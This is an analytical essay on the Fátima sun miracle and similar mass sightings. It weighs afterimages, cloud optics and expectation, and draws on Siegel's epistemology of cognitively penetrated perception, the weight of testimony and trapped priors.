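Alexander found similar reports from at least ten other places, and three of them are relevant to the role of expectation. At Lubbock, Texas, a pilgrim indexed the statements of 247 people who attended a feast day in 1988. In 2017, a crowd gathered in Benin City, Nigeria, to mark the centenary of Fátima. Astral Codex Ten's *A Buddhist Sun Miracle?* adds a report from a 1998 ceremony at the Dhammakaya Temple in Bangkok.

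| Place | Crowd | Reports about the sun | Figures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubbock | About 10,000 | Spinning (186 of 247 statements) | The Virgin (75), Jesus (64), an angel (18) |
| Bangkok | About 20,000 | Rotation, with pink, blue, purple and gold light | The founder of the temple's movement, in gold, with the sun at his abdomen |
| Benin City | About 30,000 | Movement forwards and backwards, with blue and gold light | One witness wrote of "Our Lady clothed with the Sun" |

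The sun itself did not change during the sightings in Benin City and Lubbock. In Benin City, somebody pointed at the sky during the speeches and shouted that it was happening again, but the rest of the city of about 1.5 million people apparently noticed nothing. At Lubbock, three members of one family saw the effect, while two of their relatives saw nothing.

Crowds of different religions report the same colours and rotation, but the figures they report match their own religion, which suggests that the figures have a different cause. The Bangkok case is an imperfect match, though. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that nobody there described the sun falling, and that the crowd's meditation may have contributed. Some of the Thai witnesses may also have heard of Fátima.

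### The idea of a mass hallucination

Sceptics often call the events at Fátima a mass hallucination. Alexander looked for precedents and found none in which most of a crowd of thousands had the same vivid hallucination at the same moment. In 1938, people in Halifax, England, reported attacks by a knifeman, but several later admitted that they had made their stories up. In 1995, Hindus around the world saw statues of the god Ganesh drink milk, and the milk did disappear, because the stone drew it up by capillary action. In outbreaks of koro, men become convinced that their penises are shrinking into their bodies, but these panics spread over days or weeks and rarely affect most of a village.

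Alexander's readers supplied a closer parallel, which he discusses in *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima* on Astral Codex Ten. About 60 pupils at the Ariel School in Zimbabwe said they had seen a silver craft land and beings come out of it. A few days earlier, a Russian rocket had burned up over the country and set off a wave of UFO reports. Alexander agreed that the Ariel School case was the kind of event he had said basically never happens. Critics, however, accuse later investigators of asking the children leading questions.

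He therefore proposed that expectation amplified an illusion at Fátima. He argued that staring at the sun can occasionally make it seem to spin and change colour, and that this happens faster when thin cloud covers the sun and people are looking for something strange.

The best evidence for such an illusion comes from people who saw something like it without a crowd. August Meessen, a Belgian physicist, looked at the low sun in November 2002 and saw it turn into a grey disc with a brilliant ring. In a longer trial that December, he saw pink, deep blue, red and green, but no motion. Stöckl, a German professor, reported that after almost a minute a dark blue disc seemed to cover the sun, leaving a ring at the edge. The sun then appeared to rotate rapidly.

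Both men were investigating sun miracles and knew what to look for, but several of Alexander's readers remembered seeing the sun spin when they did not. One had stared at the sun as a child because people kept warning against it before an eclipse, and remembered a silvery disc with a sharp rim, colour changes and vivid spinning. Another, from a non-religious family, remembered a discoloured disc swirling slowly around the sun's bright outline. These readers volunteered their memories after reading about Fátima, and the reading may have shaped what they remembered. But if even a few of the memories are accurate, people can see the sun spin without expecting to.

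### Two people looking at the same sun

Medjugorje, a village in Bosnia, has drawn pilgrims since 1981, when six children there said they had seen the Virgin. Many visitors have reported a spinning sun, often at about 6:40 in the evening, the usual time of the apparitions. Alexander went there with his wife in April 2026 and describes the visit in Astral Codex Ten's *Waiting For The Miracle*.

He hoped to find out how common the experience was, but few people would talk to him. A shopkeeper who had lived there for 20 years had never seen anything unusual in the sun, and neither had a hotel clerk who had been in the job for six months. The journalist Andrew Brown (2026) recalls in *What does an atheist do if they witness a miracle?* that he also saw nothing out of the ordinary when he visited in 1993.

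Alexander had also planned to test suggestion by grabbing his wife's shoulder at 6:35, pointing at the sun and shouting that the miracle had begun. But at 6:33 she grabbed his shoulder and shouted the same thing in earnest. She said the sun had become a disc that didn't hurt to look at, and that it was changing colour and pulsing or strobing. After about 30 seconds it went back to normal. Her eyes were streaming, and a white spot in the middle of her vision took a few minutes to fade.

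Alexander saw the ordinary sun behind thin cloud, too bright to look at for more than a few seconds. The afterimages seemed odd and rather violent to him, but he wouldn't have noticed them if she hadn't spoken. A week or two later, before a rainstorm at home in California, he saw similar afterimages and called her outside. She saw the whole effect again.

Two people who had come for the same purpose looked at the same sun, and an excited announcement from someone he trusted did not make him see what she saw. This counts against suggestion as a complete explanation. But it doesn't show why their experiences differed, because she stared for half a minute and he could not. Something about her eyes may have made the sun bearable, and staring for that long may have caused what she saw.

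### What strong light does to the eye

Alexander now explains the effect mainly by afterimages and related changes in the eye.

The experience begins with a sun that looks dim. How bright something looks depends partly on its surroundings, which is why a grey patch looks darker on white paper than on black. A veiled sun surrounded by brightly lit cloud may look pale for the same reason. People who find they can look at the sun will probably be surprised and keep looking.

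Staring then produces an afterimage. Strong light breaks down the pigments in the cones, the eye's colour receptors, faster than the eye can replace them, so the exposed part of the retina responds weakly. The three kinds of cone, sensitive mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths, recover at different rates. As the balance between them shifts, the afterimage can look yellow, then pink, then blue. If the person is still looking at the sun, the afterimage lies on top of it, and the sun seems to change colour.

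The motion probably comes from the eyes, which constantly drift slightly and then correct themselves with tiny jumps called microsaccades. An afterimage moves with the eye but the sun doesn't, so the two keep moving out of alignment. The sun is about half a degree wide. If the eye moves by a tenth of a degree, one edge of the sun's image falls on fresh receptors and looks like a bright crescent, while the rest of the disc stays dull. Robert Darwin, Charles Darwin's father, described almost exactly this effect when he looked at the midday sun for as long as he could bear. The disc turned pale, and a luminous crescent seemed to swing from one edge to the other because his eye was unsteady.

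Alexander admits that he can't properly explain the spinning, but Darwin's crescent may be the missing part of the explanation. If it appears first on one side of the disc and then on another, the rim could seem to rotate, just as two squares flashing in turn can look like one square moving. The direction would be ambiguous, and several witnesses did see it reverse. One was Luigi Cortesi, a priest who opposed the apparitions reported at Ghiaie in Italy in 1944 and was dismayed to see the sun there spin one way and then the other. A reader who had stared at the sun as a child also remembered being able to strengthen or weaken the spinning by shifting their eyes slightly.

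An afterimage of the sun covers only a small part of what a person sees, so it can't turn a whole landscape purple. To explain the purple, Alexander suggests that ultraviolet light caused chromatopsia, a temporary condition in which white things look coloured. According to the medical paper he cites, red vision after bright light is fairly common in people whose natural lens is missing or replaced. But a healthy lens blocks most ultraviolet, so it seems unlikely to have affected thousands of people this way at once.

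Ordinary colour adaptation is a simpler possibility. One reader faced the sun for a minute with closed eyes and found that the whole world looked blue-green afterwards. Eyelids let through mainly red light, which makes the long-wavelength cones less sensitive across the entire retina. A bright sky or a brightly lit cloud could also affect a large part of the retina, though perhaps not strongly enough to produce the deep colours people described at Fátima.

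### Patterns from flickering light

Light can also make people see patterns and colours that are not in the light itself. In the nineteenth century the Czech physiologist Jan Purkinje described the chequered patterns he saw when he faced a bright light with his eyes closed and waved his fingers in front of them. A plain white lamp that flashes about ten times a second makes many people see grids, spirals and moving colours. A spinning black-and-white disc can look coloured because the visual system's colour channels respond to the flicker at different speeds.

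People see these things whether or not they have reason to expect them. Their form comes from how the eye and visual cortex respond to light, so a strong prior for spirals isn't needed to explain it. The comparison with Fátima is limited, because clouds cross the sun much too slowly to make its light flicker at this rate. Blinks and eye movements interrupt the light more often, but irregularly.

Staring at a steady light can be enough to make its colour seem to change. A reader of Astral Codex Ten remembered staring at sunlit frosted glass in a primary-school classroom. The glow was too faint to be dangerous, but after a minute or two it shifted through intense red, blue, gold and purple. Some Buddhists practise fire kasina, a meditation in which they look at a flame or lamp and then concentrate on the afterimage. Daniel Ingram, an experienced practitioner, told Alexander that the afterimage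 can change colour, spin, and seem to approach or recede. Advanced effects usually take days of practice, but Ingram said that nearly everyone can see the afterimage change. When Alexander tried it with a ceiling lamp, he saw nothing like the descriptions of Fátima.

### Could the sun have been dim enough?

Ethan Muse, who defends the miracle, disputes Alexander's explanation in Motiva Credibilitatis' *It Wasn't The Sun!* He argues that if cloud had dimmed the sun enough for people to stare at it in comfort, its light would have been too weak to disturb their vision.

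Muse supports this with a calculation. The midday sun has a luminance, or surface brightness, of about a billion candelas per square metre, and he puts the limit for comfortable viewing at about 1,000, so cloud would have to reduce the light a millionfold. By the Beer–Lambert law, the fraction of direct light that gets through a cloud is e^(−τ), where τ is the cloud's optical depth. A millionfold reduction requires an optical depth of about 14. Muse says cloud this thick would scatter so much light that the disc would blur or vanish.

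His comfort limit seems too low. People gaze comfortably at the full moon in a dark sky, though it looks about as large as the sun and has a luminance of a few thousand candelas per square metre. White paper in full sunlight reaches about 25,000. If people can tolerate 50,000 from a small disc in daylight, an optical depth of about 10 would dim the sun enough, and the disc could still be brighter than the cloud around it.

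A thin veil of cloud would also have left the sun too bright by Alexander's own figures. He thinks the effect needs a luminance of about 10,000, and he relies on a language model's estimate that a hardly noticeable veil with an optical depth of 2 or 3 could have dimmed the sun enough. But an optical depth of 3 lets through 5 per cent of the direct light, which leaves the midday sun at about 50 million, 5,000 times the luminance he thinks is needed. A thin veil could make the midday sun look like the sun on a clear evening, but the cloud would have had to be much thicker for people to look at the sun comfortably.

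Readers of Astral Codex Ten who describe themselves as physicists added that large cloud particles deflect most light only slightly, so the sun can still look like a disc. The typical deflection angle is roughly the light's wavelength divided by the particle's width. For a water droplet 20 micrometres wide, it is about 1.6 degrees, three times the sun's apparent width, so the deflected light forms a broad glow. For an ice crystal 100 micrometres wide, it is about 0.3 degrees, which keeps the light close to the disc. One of these readers remembered seeing a disc-like sun mostly in Utah in winter, when the clouds are probably icy.

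It is less certain whether there was enough cloud at Fátima. Muse found 15 accounts that describe the clouds clearly, and in all of them the clouds parted or crossed the sun only now and then. José Garrett, a lawyer who gave one of the most detailed accounts, ruled out fog, but other witnesses wrote of transparent gauze or a diaphanous veil. Alexander suggests that a thick lower layer of cloud broke up and revealed a thinner one above it, which some people noticed and others didn't.

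Cloud may not be essential, because the eye also adapts. Meessen saw the grey disc in a clear sky, though with a low sun, and several readers remembered the sun becoming dull and bearable after a few seconds. Adaptation would help with Muse's dilemma, since the sun could remain bright enough to affect the retina after it had stopped looking bright. But it doesn't explain the account of a man who saw the effect at Medjugorje about 25 years ago and told Alexander that the sun was already spinning when he looked up.

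### Afterimages and injuries

If the crowd had been staring at a bright sun, many people should have seen afterimages, or spots in their vision, and some should have injured their eyes. Alexander concedes that the lack of reported afterimages is strange. Garrett shut and covered his eyes to check for damage, and still saw a purple landscape when he opened them.

Some people may have described afterimages without recognising them. A newspaper account mentions yellow stains on white handkerchiefs, dark skirts, trees and stones. One nobleman saw pink and yellow spots along the horizon. A lawyer wrote that wherever people looked, they saw dim, oval patches of light at seemingly equal distances. Someone who glances several times at the sun and then looks around will see much the same thing, because each glance leaves a separate afterimage that moves with the eyes.

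Staring at the sun can permanently damage the retina, and doctors have treated pilgrims for such injuries. One woman at Medjugorje saw the sun turn deep green with a gold rim, and another saw it dance and change from orange to black to white. Both had eye damage afterwards, so the light was certainly strong in these cases. A man who had seen "a vision" there stared at the sun for 45 minutes the next day, hoping for another. He injured his eyes but had no second vision, so hope and a long stare evidently don't always produce one.

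Alexander uses the American eclipse of 2017 to explain why Fátima produced no known wave of blindness. He estimates that 10 million people looked at the eclipse carelessly, while a survey found only 113 patients with eye damage. His estimate is little more than a guess, and people with mild injuries may never see a doctor, but most people who stare at the sun briefly do seem to escape serious harm.

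A few witnesses insisted they had seen the colours without looking at the sun. One avoided looking at it for fear of optical illusions, but still saw different colours on people's faces and on a lady's white hat. Alexander attributes such details to unreliable memory. He may be right, but this is the least satisfying part of his explanation, because he accepts other witnesses' testimony about the same colours.

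### Witnesses far from the crowd

Muse's other main argument is that people saw the event from many kilometres away, where the crowd could not have influenced them. He thinks that both they and the crowd mistook a real object for the sun. The philosopher Philippe Dalleur has tried to locate this object from shadows in photographs of the crowd. As Eukaryote Writes Blog (2025) explains, Dalleur puts the light source at about 29 degrees above the horizon, although the sun should have been at about 40. Georgia Ray, who writes that blog, told Alexander that the calculation has so many uncertain steps that the sun's true position might fall within its margin of error.

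The strongest distant reports come from Alburitel, a village about 15 kilometres away, where two groups said they saw the sun spin and fall. But the villagers had heard that the miracle would involve the heavens, and had blackened glass with candle smoke that morning to watch the sun safely. They shared the crowd's expectation and were looking at the same sun, probably through similar weather.

Muse also found reports from beaches 120 and 160 kilometres away, where he thinks nobody would have expected a miracle. These are harder for Alexander to explain, but they are a problem for Muse too, because an object visible at that distance should have astonished people in Lisbon, Coimbra and Porto. Alexander estimates that even within 20 miles (32 kilometres) of Fátima, 150,000 people outside the crowd should have been able to see it, yet only a handful of accounts survive.

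### How much the numbers prove

The commentator Richard Hanania thinks Alexander is too impressed by the size of the crowd. Alexander wrote that he knew of no confirmed mass hallucination on this scale. Hanania replies that confirming one would mean proving that nothing was there, which is difficult. He adds that Alexander readily dismisses a comparable report from Iran. He suspects that Fátima seems more credible to these writers only because their circle includes Christians but no Shia Muslims.

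Someone replying beneath the article, evidently Alexander, accepts part of this. Fifty witnesses are much better than one, because a single witness may be lying or unusually suggestible. Going from 50 to 50,000 adds little, since a powerful illusion would fool the larger crowd just as easily. The number of witnesses shows that ordinary people in that situation would report a spinning sun, but not why they would. Even that conclusion assumes the witnesses were reasonably independent, which is doubtful when they share an expectation and can hear one another shouting.

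### What expectation may have contributed

John Schilling, one of Alexander's readers, proposed a version of the strong-prior theory in which people interpret unfamiliar things in the sky through an "overweighted, culturally-transmitted prior". On his account, nineteenth-century Americans saw airships, their grandchildren saw flying saucers, and Catholics hoping for a miracle saw one when the sun looked slightly odd.

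This fits the interpretation better than the colours do. Most of the pilgrims were waiting for a miracle without knowing what form it would take, so they had no particular reason to expect pink, purple or a rotating rim. Cortesi, who saw all this while hoping not to, looked again through smoked glasses and a telescope, and the sun still seemed to spin. He blamed his dazzled eyes for the colours he saw on faces and trees, but he was unsure about the spinning. Domingos Pinto Coelho, a Catholic lawyer who was at Fátima, looked at the half-clouded sun again some days later, when no miracle was expected, and saw the same colours and rotation. He knew by then what to look for, so expectation may still have influenced what he saw. Historians also disagree about how far to trust his report. Costa Brochado thought that Coelho's articles had a political purpose, whereas Stanley Jaki, a priest and physicist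 who wrote a book on Fátima, considered him entirely truthful.

Expectation almost certainly made people look at the sun. Hardly anyone normally stares at it for ten seconds, so an effect that takes that long to appear could go unnoticed for years. At Fátima, somebody shouted and tens of thousands of people looked up together.

It also kept them looking. Henrique Weiss de Oliveira, a doctor, glanced at the sun during a gathering at Fátima in October 1922 and saw nothing. He tried again in May 1923, when people around him urged him to persist. After a long effort he saw what they were describing, something like almond petals falling from a great height. Either his eyes needed the time, or his companions gradually persuaded him.

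People also had to describe what they saw. Witnesses at Fátima often compared the sun to a firework wheel, while those at Medjugorje more often say that it pulses. Alexander wonders whether an early description at Fátima led others to interpret a shimmering rim as a spinning one. Experimenters could test this by asking volunteers to look at a safe, moderately bright disc, telling half of them to expect rotation and half to expect pulsing, and then having everyone adjust a moving image until it matched what they saw. If both groups chose the same image but described it differently, the expectation would have changed only their words.

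### Figures in the sun and a face in the moon

Afterimages can't explain the religious figures. At Lubbock, 30 per cent of the recorded statements mentioned the Virgin and 26 per cent Jesus. At Fátima, 5 to 10 per cent of the accounts include such figures. One couple looking through binoculars said they could see a ladder near the sun, with Saint Joseph and the child Jesus. No known property of the retina produces images like these, so their content must come from what people already had in mind.

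The process could still begin with the light. Ingram says that suggestion can change what appears within an afterimage, and that on retreat he could shape it into dragons of any colour he liked. The people in Bangkok had reportedly just been meditating, and a typical exercise at their temple is to picture a Buddha with a crystal sphere in his belly. They then saw their founder in the sky with the sun in his belly. If the brain adds imagined and sensory signals together, as Dijkstra and Fleming propose, a practised mental image and a shimmering disc might combine into a figure that seemed real.

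In 2025 Alexander compared these visions to Charles Bonnet syndrome, but that usually develops months or years after a loss of sight, not after a few seconds of dazzle. In 2026 he put more weight on errors of memory. Witnesses to a shocking event often add details that fit their idea of such events, and someone who has seen the sun dance may later remember the Virgin beside it. Nobody recorded what these people said while they were still looking, so we can't tell whether their perception or their memory changed.

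Sometimes there seems to be no stimulus at all. A comment on Hanania's article quotes the linguist Daniel Everett, who lived among the Pirahã people of the Amazon. One morning the villagers pointed to a beach less than 100 metres away and insisted that they could see a spirit there. Everett and his young daughter saw only sand. But he couldn't tell whether the villagers saw a figure or were confident for some other reason that a spirit was present.

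The moon is a clearer case than the sun, because people can look at it comfortably and its markings never change. In late 1978, as the revolution grew in Iran, a rumour spread that devout believers would see Ayatollah Khomeini's face in the next full moon. According to an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, millions of people recognised him on 27 November and cheered from their rooftops, and even a communist newspaper declared that the whole nation had seen his face. After reading this, Alexander looked at the moon and could not make it look like Khomeini or anyone else he tried.

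Unlike the pilgrims at Fátima, the Iranians knew exactly what they were supposed to see. The moon's dark patches are vague enough for different cultures to see a man, a maiden or a rabbit in them. A prior should most influence what people see when they have a detailed expectation and the pattern is ambiguous, as when viewers of a two-tone picture suddenly recognise the object in it. But the Iranians were also under strong pressure to agree, since people said that only "miscreants and bastards" would fail to see the face.

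The date is also a problem. The moon was full on 14 November, and by the 27th it was a thin crescent that rose shortly before dawn, with almost no lit surface on which to see a face. Either the account has the wrong date or many people were cheering for a face they had not seen. A second wave of reports came on 13 January 1979, when the moon was full. If people had separately traced the face on a photograph of the moon that night, their drawings might have shown whether they all saw the same one.

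## Whether strong priors explain strange sightings

UFO watchers at Warminster and Catholics at Fátima both reported things in the sky that fit their beliefs. In a comment in Astral Codex Ten, John Schilling attributes both to the same "overweighted, culturally-transmitted prior". He argues that most people spend little time looking at the sky and fail to recognise anything slightly unusual in it. They then see what their culture has taught them to expect, including details the real object could not have supplied. He says Americans saw airships in the 1880s and 1890s and flying saucers from the 1950s to the 1980s.

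The best support for the idea that strong priors shape strange sightings is that people from different periods and religions describe much the same things in the sky differently. Some people who saw burning meteors in 1913 described an airship, and some who saw burning debris in 1968 described a cigar-shaped craft with windows. A single explanation is also simpler than separate ones, such as swamp gas for one UFO, a weather balloon for another and a large oarfish for a sea serpent. But strong priors can't replace those explanations entirely, because expecting saucers doesn't explain why there was a light in the sky.

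Culture can also influence what people call something they see without changing how it looks. As a child, one of Alexander's readers used to stare at the sun through the car window, and saw a crisp pale-blue disc circling it. The disc was probably an afterimage, but it was the colour of Neptune in the child's books, so the child asked whether Neptune was about to hit the earth. A pilgrim might have seen the same disc and called it a sign from heaven.

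### Small effects and dramatic sightings

In experiments, expectation has not made people see anything as dramatic as a flying saucer. It makes them somewhat more likely to report faint dots and has little measurable effect with clear pictures. The best defence of the strong-priors explanation is that experiments measure averages, while sightings are rare events that someone thought worth reporting. Suppose one glance in 100,000 at an ambiguous light produces a vivid false craft. An experiment with 40 people and 500 trials each has only 20,000 trials, so it would probably miss the effect. But if a million people each glanced at such a light once a night for ten nights, there would be about 100 false sightings.

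Small average effects are compatible with a few spectacular errors. But rare lies, jokes and failures of memory could also produce a few strange reports, so this doesn't favour strong priors over any of them. Rare errors also don't explain Fátima, where most of the crowd apparently saw something.

Experimenters may also have used the wrong stimuli. Another reader, who stared at the sun repeatedly at the age of about 10 to 13, remembered its centre turning into a dull disc that shifted between purple, silver, blue and green. When the child expected silver, the disc usually looked silver. This is one childhood memory, but the disc it describes was vivid and had no settled colour, and few laboratory stimuli have both properties. Researchers could look for the same effect with a safe light.

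### Where the prior comes from

Hardly anyone has recorded what witnesses expected before a sighting. When someone reports seeing the Virgin Mary, investigators usually infer that the person had a strong prior for her, then use that prior to explain the report. The crowd at Lubbock gathered in 1988, when Americans, by Schilling's dates, were still seeing flying saucers. The pilgrims presumably knew about saucers too, so the same explanation would have fitted if they had reported those instead.

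Any side in a dispute can use an explanation this flexible. Alexander remembered seeing the sun as a sharp, pale disc through cloud, and 13 of 16 people in an online poll said they had seen the same thing. Ethan Muse replied that Alexander had misremembered and that those who agreed with him had been influenced by suggestion. Alexander found it strange that Muse, who had not doubted eyewitnesses until then, doubted these.

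Litwin and Miłkowski describe a related problem. "Precision", "expectation" and "belief" have technical meanings in predictive processing, but writers often move from these to ordinary confidence, expectation and belief, as if using the same word showed that they were connected. A pilgrim who expects a miracle has an expectation in the everyday sense, but we would need further evidence to show that her visual system assigns a high probability to a spinning disc.

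Schilling's supporters could answer that a culture leaves its own records. A historian could list the flying machines in newspapers and novels before a wave of sightings, then check whether witnesses' descriptions match that list better than a list from 20 years later. The occasion matters too, since people at a Catholic feast have more reason to expect Mary than a flying saucer. This is a good way to test predictions about groups and periods, but it can't establish what a particular witness expected or whether the expectation changed what that witness saw.

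### Explanations that leave the experience unchanged

The philosopher Susanna Siegel, in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2011), sets a strict standard for such a change. A belief or mood "penetrates" an experience only if it could make people see something differently even when they attend to the same thing in the same conditions. Looking in a different place doesn't count. For example, someone who has learned to recognise pines may look at the shape of the leaves, but a novice who looked at the same places would see the same thing.

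Siegel also lists other ways to explain an apparent case of cognitive penetration. A depressed person may believe that everything looks grey when it doesn't. Someone may see the same shapes and colours as before but judge them differently. Or a decrepit house may look sinister all along, but only people who think a villain lived there notice. The same alternatives could explain the drone reports.

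Memory and conversation can then alter a witness's account, and selective reporting can make a rare mistake look common. Suppose 1,000 people see a burning rocket and 20 of them mistake it for a craft. If half of those 20 write to the authorities, but only 1 per cent of the others do, the authorities will receive about 20 reports. About half of these will describe a craft, although only 2 per cent of the witnesses thought they saw one.

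Proponents of strong priors can point to cases that these processes don't easily explain, such as the watchers in Sussex who saw far more lights than their photographs showed. But few sightings have a photographic record like this, and for most of them the evidence doesn't require assuming that expectation changed what witnesses experienced.

### Witnesses who expected something else

Some witnesses say they expected nothing unusual. The mother of one of Alexander's readers was about 18 when she went on a religious walk at Gallinaro in Italy. While she was eating a sandwich, the sun seemed to come closer and go back three or four times, which frightened her. She says she had not been staring at the sun and learned about such effects only later. A monk who doubted the apparitions at Ghiaie was working in his monastery when he saw the sun behave strangely and a white cross appear in the sky.

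Others expected a miracle and saw nothing. Around 2009, crowds of perhaps 500 to 1,000 gathered each month in the Brazilian countryside to see Jesus and Mary in the sun. One devout woman who never questioned the event saw nothing unusual, and neither did her daughter. The pilgrim who told Alexander about seeing the sun spin instantly at Medjugorje had known about Fátima, but not that others had seen the sun spin at Medjugorje. On a later visit, the pilgrim knew about those sightings, but nothing happened.

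The usual reply is that a prior can be unconscious and need not be a prediction about that particular day. This is plausible for the monk, who had lived among crosses for years. But if lifelong familiarity is enough, almost any image a witness reports counts as expected, and the theory rules out very little. The reply is less convincing for the woman with the sandwich, because nothing in her upbringing obviously suggested a pulsating sun. The effect of light on her eyes is a more likely cause. Her story is weak evidence either way, since she told it some 50 years later and had heard of similar cases by then.

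### A fair test

In a fair test, researchers would randomly lead some volunteers to expect a large craft and others to expect a small drone, then ask them all to write down how large, bright and distant they thought it would look. The volunteers would then see a light whose properties the researchers knew. While it was still visible, each person would work alone to adjust an image on a screen to match it, before saying what they thought it was. Some would repeat the match a week later, and some would discuss the light with others first, so researchers could measure how much memory and conversation added to any effect of expectation.

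The theory predicts that the difference between the two groups' matches will shrink as the light becomes less blurred. Suppose their expectations about size differ by 10 units, each with a precision of 1. If the light is so blurred that the signal also has a precision of 1, the groups' matches should differ by 5 units. With a signal precision of 4 they should differ by 2 units, and with a precision of 16 by about 0.6. Researchers could roughly measure the signal's precision from the scatter in the answers of a third group with no particular expectation. They could then estimate the strength of the prior at one level of blur and use it to predict the results at the others.

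If the groups differed as much when the view was clear as when it was blurred, the weighted-average account would be wrong, and a wish to please the researchers would become a more likely explanation.

The Georgia Skeptics made an observation without any of these controls at Conyers, in the US state of Georgia, where people had reported sun miracles. They set up a telescope with a protective filter, and more than 200 people looked at the sun through such filters without seeing anything unusual. Alexander objects that the account doesn't say whether anyone was seeing a miracle without the telescope at the time. The filter also removed the glare that could have caused an illusion. The result is good evidence that the sun itself looked normal, but we can't tell from it whether an afterimage or a strong prior explains the reported miracles.

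### Ten witnesses

Most evidence about sightings is testimony, and its strength depends on how independent the reports are. Suppose each report of a craft is five times as likely if a craft was there as if it wasn't. Ten independent reports would then multiply the odds that a craft was there by 5^10, or about 9.8 million. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against a craft should now put the odds at almost ten to one in favour.

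Reports are independent if, once we know whether a craft was there, one witness's report doesn't help us predict another's. They aren't independent if all ten witnesses came to the same hill hoping for a craft and looked at the same ambiguous light. In an extreme case, a misleading light appears on one in five of the nights without a craft, and all ten people report a craft. On the other nights without a craft, nobody does. When there is a craft, everyone reports it. Because the witnesses always agree, all ten reports together are only five times likelier given a craft, the same as a single report. The odds only improve from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against.

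Most real groups are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that on one in a thousand nights with no craft in the sky, a shared mistake makes everyone report one. Then no number of reports can raise the odds that a craft was there by more than a factor of a thousand, because everyone would report one on that night anyway. The strength of a group's reports therefore depends largely on how often the whole group makes the same mistake.

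There may also be fewer reports than there seem to be. The writer Standish O'Grady said that thousands of people saw strange lights in the sky at the funeral of the Irish nationalist leader Charles Stewart Parnell in 1891. His statement is only one report unless some of those people left their own accounts.

Witnesses can influence even video evidence. Alexander was initially impressed by a video from the Philippines in which the sun seemed to pulse as the crowd cried out. His readers noticed that the sun grew brighter when the camera pointed down towards the dark crowd and dimmer when it pointed up, as expected with automatic exposure. The person filming could hear the crowd and may have moved the camera in response. Alexander withdrew his claim that the video was credible.

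Famous cases are also a biased selection. Another critic argued that if there are a million opportunities for a miracle, a one-in-a-million coincidence should happen about once, and people will remember it and forget the rest. Alexander replied that the sun changing colour and falling at a predicted time seems much less likely than one in a million. His reply is a good argument against pure coincidence but a weaker one against an illusion, because the prediction brought the crowd together and gave people a reason to look at the sun.

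### Evidence from an experience that a belief has shaped

Witnesses often say they believe in something strange because they saw it for themselves. Siegel argues that an experience is weaker evidence for a belief that helped produce it. In her main example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her, and this makes his face look angry to her, which she takes as confirmation. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle in which Jill tells Jack a rumour, he forgets where he heard it and tells it back to her, and she counts his word as new support. She also cites early microscope users who believed that sperm cells contained tiny embryos and said they could see them.

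Siegel's argument can be put in terms of probability. If Jack would look angry to Jill whatever his mood, her experience is equally likely whether he is angry or calm, so it should leave her belief unchanged. Suppose instead that he looks angry to her 90 per cent of the time when he is angry and 60 per cent of the time when he is calm. An angry look then favours anger by only 1.5 to 1. For someone without her fear, the figures might be 90 and 10 per cent, and the same look would favour anger by 9 to 1.

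Existing knowledge can also improve perception. Siegel suggests that an X-ray may look different to a radiologist because of her training. If X-rays look abnormal to her mainly when there is a tumour, the training has made her experience better evidence of tumours.

Siegel mainly argues against dogmatism, the view that if something looks a certain way to you, and you have no reason to doubt it, you are justified in believing it. A dogmatist could reply that Jill can't help how Jack looks to her, just as she couldn't if a random event in her brain had caused the experience. Siegel answers that we do hold people responsible for confusion, vanity and clinging to a belief against the evidence. The dogmatist might also require people to double-check whenever they see what they already believed. But people usually expect chairs in a classroom, and surely don't need a second look before believing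 the chairs are there.

Another reply is that Siegel's cases are a problem for nearly everyone. Tucker (2014) argues that they are even worse for reliabilists, who think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Other philosophers deny that an experience can be reasonable or unreasonable. According to *Experience and Epistemic Structure*, the orthodox view is that people draw conclusions but passively receive experiences. Even if that is correct, an experience that would have occurred anyway is poor evidence.

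Andy Clark accepts that experiences can be irrational but thinks this is much rarer than Siegel suggests. He thinks the test is whether a person stays open to correction over time. Someone who mistakes a big cat in the fog for a familiar dinosaur, for instance, will correct the mistake when the animal roars or meows. Siegel's *The Rationality of Perception* (2018) responds to Clark's commentary by arguing that a belief can be badly founded even if its owner would readily give it up. One example is the belief that guests left a party at midnight because they feared sunburn from the snacks. Siegel grants for the sake of argument that expectation may deserve more weight in fog, but points out that Jill can see Jack clearly.

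Seeing a light at night is more like seeing in fog. A watcher who relies on expectation may be perceiving as sensibly as the conditions allow, so Clark's defence could show that the watcher isn't irrational. It wouldn't make the sighting better evidence for a craft, because expectation contributed much of what the watcher saw.

### Trapped priors

If a person keeps treating experiences shaped by a belief as fresh evidence for it, the belief may become impossible to shift. Alexander (2021), in *Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality*, describes someone with a phobia of dogs who spends time in a room with a calm Rottweiler. The fear makes the visit terrifying, so the person leaves with another memory of a terrifying dog. Alexander thinks political and religious beliefs can become trapped in the same way, and that strong emotion makes this more likely by reducing the influence of raw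 experience.

A strong prior alone wouldn't have this result, because evidence against it should still weaken it a little. People may remember what they decided a sighting was but forget how unsure they were. Suppose a UFO enthusiast has counted 90 of the last 100 strange lights as craft. She then sees a light whose appearance is four times as likely if it is an aeroplane as if it is a craft. The odds that it is a craft fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69 per cent. If she added 0.69 to her tally of craft, the chance she gives the following light of being a craft would fall from 90 to 89.8 per cent. If she records a whole craft instead, it rises to 90.1 per cent, even though the evidence favoured an aeroplane.

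A sceptic can make the same mistake. If he has counted 99 of the last 100 lights as aircraft, and the next light's appearance is 20 times more likely if it is something unknown than if it is an aircraft, the odds still favour an aircraft by 99 to 20. He records another aircraft and becomes slightly more confident. His expectation might also make an ambiguous light look more like an aeroplane, and then Siegel's argument applies to him too. His report of seeing a plane is weak evidence if the light would have looked like one to him anyway.

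In the dissertation *When people hold weird beliefs and can't give them up*, Kaltenboeck (2016) calls some convictions "hijacking beliefs" because their effects can shield them from evidence, even in a healthy mind. They fit a wide range of experiences, influence what people later see and do, and make contrary information seem unreliable. The main example is belief in the supernatural, but Kaltenboeck also asks whether a scientific worldview is just another case.

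One way to test whether a sceptic's prior is trapped is to ask what would change their mind. Alexander imagines the Pope pointing his staff at Mount Everest and blowing it up, then doing the same to other mountains on request. A sceptic who would reconsider after that has a very low prior for miracles, but not a trapped one. Someone with a prior of zero could never reconsider, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero.

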